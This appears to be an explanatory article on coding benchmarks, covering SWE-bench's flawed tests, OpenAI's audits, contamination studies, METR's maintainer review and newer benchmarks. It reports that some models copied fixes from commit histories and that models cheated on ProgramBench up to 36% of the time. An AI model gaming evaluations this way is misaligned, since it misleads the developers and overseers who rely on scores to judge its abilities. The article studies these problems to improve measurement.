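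The term "agent-computer interface" (ACI) spread beyond the paper in 2024. On the Latent Space podcast, the speakers said that Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition, had a good ACI, and Yao applied the term to search services built for models. He also guessed that good, reliable tools were "probably like 90% of the whole agent". The 2026 comparisons make that figure look far too high for current models, at least in terms of how many tasks they solve.

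Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, think agent-computer interfaces may be only a temporary fix. They argue that developers should design software for agents from the start, with clearly defined functions that agents can call directly, instead of adding a layer to programs made for people. They offer no experiments, and mini-SWE-agent is a reason to doubt their argument, at least in coding, because its models do very well with a command line designed for people.

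## How did SWE-bench become the standard measure, and can its scores still be trusted?

SWE-bench got little attention when it came out in October 2023. Yang recalled in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*, a 2026 podcast interview, that even supportive colleagues told him it looked impossible. That changed in March 2024, when Cognition used the benchmark to launch Devin. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, someone at Cognition emailed Yang two weeks before the launch to say "we have a good number".

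Cognition reported in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) that Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%, in a random sample from the benchmark's 2,294. Cognition compared this with Claude 2's scores of 1.96%, or 4.80% when Claude 2 received the right files. The comparison favored Devin, because Claude 2 made a single attempt without running any code, while Devin could work for up to 45 minutes and test its changes. SWE-agent reached 12.47% on the full benchmark in the same year. With a sample of 570, chance could shift Devin's score by almost 3 points either way, so the two agents were roughly level.

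Cognition's report also described two weaknesses that later mattered. One Django test required an error message whose exact wording the issue never gave, so no agent could pass it without having seen the test. Agents could also find the human fix in a project's later history, so Cognition deleted that history before each run.

### SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024 the top agents scored 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on SWE-bench Lite. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. One of these was acting autonomously, and software engineering without help was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy. If a test scores models too low, a company could miss that a model has become dangerous.

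OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argued that SWE-bench scored models too low. In one task, a scikit-learn user pointed out that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning with the exact wording they agreed on. The model sees only the user's question, so it would have to guess both the decision and the wording.

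Tasks like this are a side effect of how the Princeton team built the benchmark. Yang said in the Snorkel interview that HumanEval used paid, handwritten tests, which he and Jimenez couldn't afford, so they looked for existing ones. Programmers had written those tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion.

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task with at least one rating of 2 or more. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, 68.3% failed the screening, which left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the hardest ones as it could and sampled the rest at random to get 500.

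GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, about twice its score on the original benchmark. Some of the gain came from easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of the Verified tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing unfair tasks contributed to the gain.

Jimenez and Yang co-wrote the OpenAI post. Yao did not, although he joined OpenAI that year. He is thanked in the post only as one of the creators of the original SWE-bench.

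The two teams also rebuilt the scoring software around Docker, which InterCode had already used. The earlier version installed each project with conda, a lighter tool, and its results proved hard to reproduce on other people's computers. Yang blamed himself for that version. Jimenez had suggested Docker, but Yang had thought the downloads were too big.

### From 33% to 97%

SWE-bench Verified became the number that AI companies quoted when they released a model.

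| Date | Model | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| August 2025 | Best score at the time | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

The Opus scores up to April come from the directory There's An AI For That, and those for the two Mythos models come from R&D World (2026). The last score is Vals AI's result with mini-SWE-agent. Different teams ran these tests with different scaffolds, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

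### OpenAI's case against its own benchmark

In February 2026, when the best scores had been stuck near 80% for months, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that many of the remaining tasks were unfair and that models had seen some of the answers.

To check the tasks, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82:

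- 49 had tests that were too narrow, rejecting correct solutions over details of how the programmer wrote them.
- 26 had tests that were too wide, demanding features that the issue didn't mention.
- 7 had other problems.

In one of the narrow cases, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function, "get_annotation", that the human fix introduced. The function isn't mentioned in the issue, so a model can solve the problem and still fail because it didn't use that name. The original SWE-bench filters were supposed to remove such tasks, but they missed this one, and so did OpenAI's screening in 2024. In one of the wide cases, from SymPy, the human pull request fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the model has to pass the tests for all three.

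In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI gave a plausible reason for the oversight. An unfair test is much easier to notice when it rejects a strong model's good solution, and in 2024 no model was good enough to provide many such solutions.

### What is the highest fair score?

OpenAI's audit allows a rough estimate of the score that a perfect programmer would get without any inside knowledge. Suppose that all 82 flawed tasks are impossible and that the other 418 are fair. Then

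highest fair score = (500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The first assumption probably makes the estimate too low. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might sometimes guess the right function name. If half of them were passable, the limit would be 91.8%. The second assumption could make the estimate too high, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and o3 may have remembered some of those answers. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI deliberately audited the tasks most likely to have problems.

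Latent Space reported that the original SWE-bench team put the ceiling at 87% to 95%, which would make 25 to 65 tasks unsolvable, but it did not give the team's reasoning. Watkins said the limit was hard to estimate but that models had quite possibly already reached it.

Scores then went well past 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which means it failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were flawed tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It either worked out what the hidden tests required or had memorized it. The score doesn't show which, and neither is quite what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Score differences in this range are therefore a poor guide to which model is better at programming.

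### How much do models remember?

OpenAI first suspected a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1. This is weaker evidence than a copied answer, because an experienced Django programmer might also know this. Knowing the name still helps a model pass a test that would be unfair to anyone who didn't know it.

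OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that drew out remembered details. Some of the results are hard to explain except by memorization. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the human fix, including exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from a file in the astronomy library Astropy. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short snippet of the issue.

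GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check for leaks. The larger weakness is that OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so the examples prove that contamination exists but don't show how many points it adds to a score.

Anthropic tried to measure this for Claude Mythos Preview, as described in *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the relevant part of its *System Card* (2026), and in a companion page on the method. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then filtered out suspicious patches and compared pass rates again. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of the other models however strict the filter was.

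Copied fixes are therefore unlikely to explain the model's lead. However, the method checks for copied text, so it could miss a case like "edit_only", where a model has memorized one useful fact and generates the rest.

Memorization is also a poor explanation for most of the progress since 2023. Many of the fixes were already public when GPT-4 was trained, yet it resolved under 2% of the sample of tasks it was tested on. Models have also improved quickly on newer benchmarks where OpenAI found much less contamination.

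### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Narrow tests make scores too low, but tests can also make them too high by passing code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured this in March 2026. It asked four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

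The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and approved only 68% of them, even though the projects had merged all 47. METR divided the models' approval rates by this 68% baseline, so a 34% approval rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

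Some rejections were about style or failure to follow the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed real faults. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR warned against treating this as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones. METR also found weak evidence that maintainer approval was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it looked only at models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant.

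One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But this sample is very small, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong for other reasons.

The study is the best evidence that a score of 60% does not necessarily mean a model can handle 60% of a project's issues. It is weaker evidence against using scores to compare models, and METR said benchmarks remain useful for that.

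### The trouble with replacements

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It has larger tasks in several programming languages and comes from a separate group, which used the SWE-bench name without asking Yang. He told Latent Space that he didn't mind and called it a great benchmark. OpenAI also tested SWE-bench Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

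OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months later. In July, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and based on their verdicts, 249 were broken.

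Some of the broken tasks were too easy, because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Apart from those, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark was broken, mostly because tests were too strict or instructions too vague. If those tasks were all impossible, no model could score above about 77%. The best score was already higher than that, much as on SWE-bench Verified.

An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the unsolvable share lower, at 15% to 24%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, it had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Cognition had deleted those histories in 2024 to prevent such copying.

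OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks from scratch, because pull requests were not written to evaluate models. This would be more expensive, though AI can help with the checking.

Yang has moved away from GitHub issues. In his ProgramBench (2026), a model gets a working program and has to rebuild it in any programming language. It can run the program but can't use the internet or tools that take the program apart. ProgramBench grades only how the new program behaves, so the model doesn't have to guess hidden function names. Its 200 programs include FFmpeg, a large video tool that Yang doubts he could rebuild in a month.

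Every leading model scored 0% on ProgramBench at launch. About a week later, GPT-5.5 solved the first task, an animation called cmatrix, by writing it in Python instead of the original language. ProgramBench also has a problem with cheating. Models with internet access cheated up to 36% of the time, and nine AI judges couldn't agree on what counted as cheating.

Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI, is closer to METR's concern. It gives one score for working code and a second, "tasteful" score that also counts design and code quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 on working code, 56.8% to 46.5%, but Fable 5 led on the tasteful score, 29.1% to 15.9%. Which model is better at coding therefore depends heavily on whether quality counts, and quality is partly a matter of taste, since METR's maintainers rejected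 about a third of the human patches.

### Yao's view in "The Second Half"

Yao had argued in *The Second Half*, an essay he posted on his website in April 2025, that the usual way of replacing benchmarks was nearing its end. He divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers competed to invent better training methods, and benchmarks were secondary. He points out that the paper introducing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had over 160,000 citations, while the report on its main benchmark had about 1,300.

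Yao thinks this period ended because the field found a general recipe: train a large model on a huge amount of text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks where the model can reason before acting. He writes that a clever new method might raise a score by 5%, while the next general model raises it by 30% without aiming at that benchmark. Harder benchmarks only delay this. He concludes that in the second half, "evaluation becomes more important than training".

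SWE-bench Pro fits this prediction well. Its best score rose 57 points in eight months, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified took about 15 months to rise 48 points.

His main concern is what he calls the utility problem, which is that AI had beaten people at exams and programming contests but the economy had barely changed. He suspects this is because tests differ from real work in basic ways. For example, most tests leave the agent alone until it finishes, while real work involves talking to people along the way. A year later, the same difference affected METR's study, which compared agents that had one attempt with people who could revise their work.

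His second example is about learning on the job. A benchmark treats its tasks as independent and averages the results. An engineer at Google gets better at fixing issues as she becomes familiar with the company's code, but an agent can solve many issues in the same codebase "without gaining such familiarity". This applies to SWE-bench, which he helped create. It has 850 tasks from Django, and in a standard run the agent starts afresh on each one.

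The essay doesn't explain everything that went wrong with SWE-bench. A test that requires an unstated function name is a bad test, and a benchmark with memory and human conversation could contain many like it. More realistic tests may even be harder to check, since a simulated user or a long project gives designers more chances to make mistakes. But fixing every test in SWE-bench would not address Yao's second complaint. He wrote that researchers had already built long-term memory for agents but lacked proper benchmarks to show why it was needed. One way to start would be to have an agent attempt the Django tasks in date order and let it keep its notes from one task to the next.
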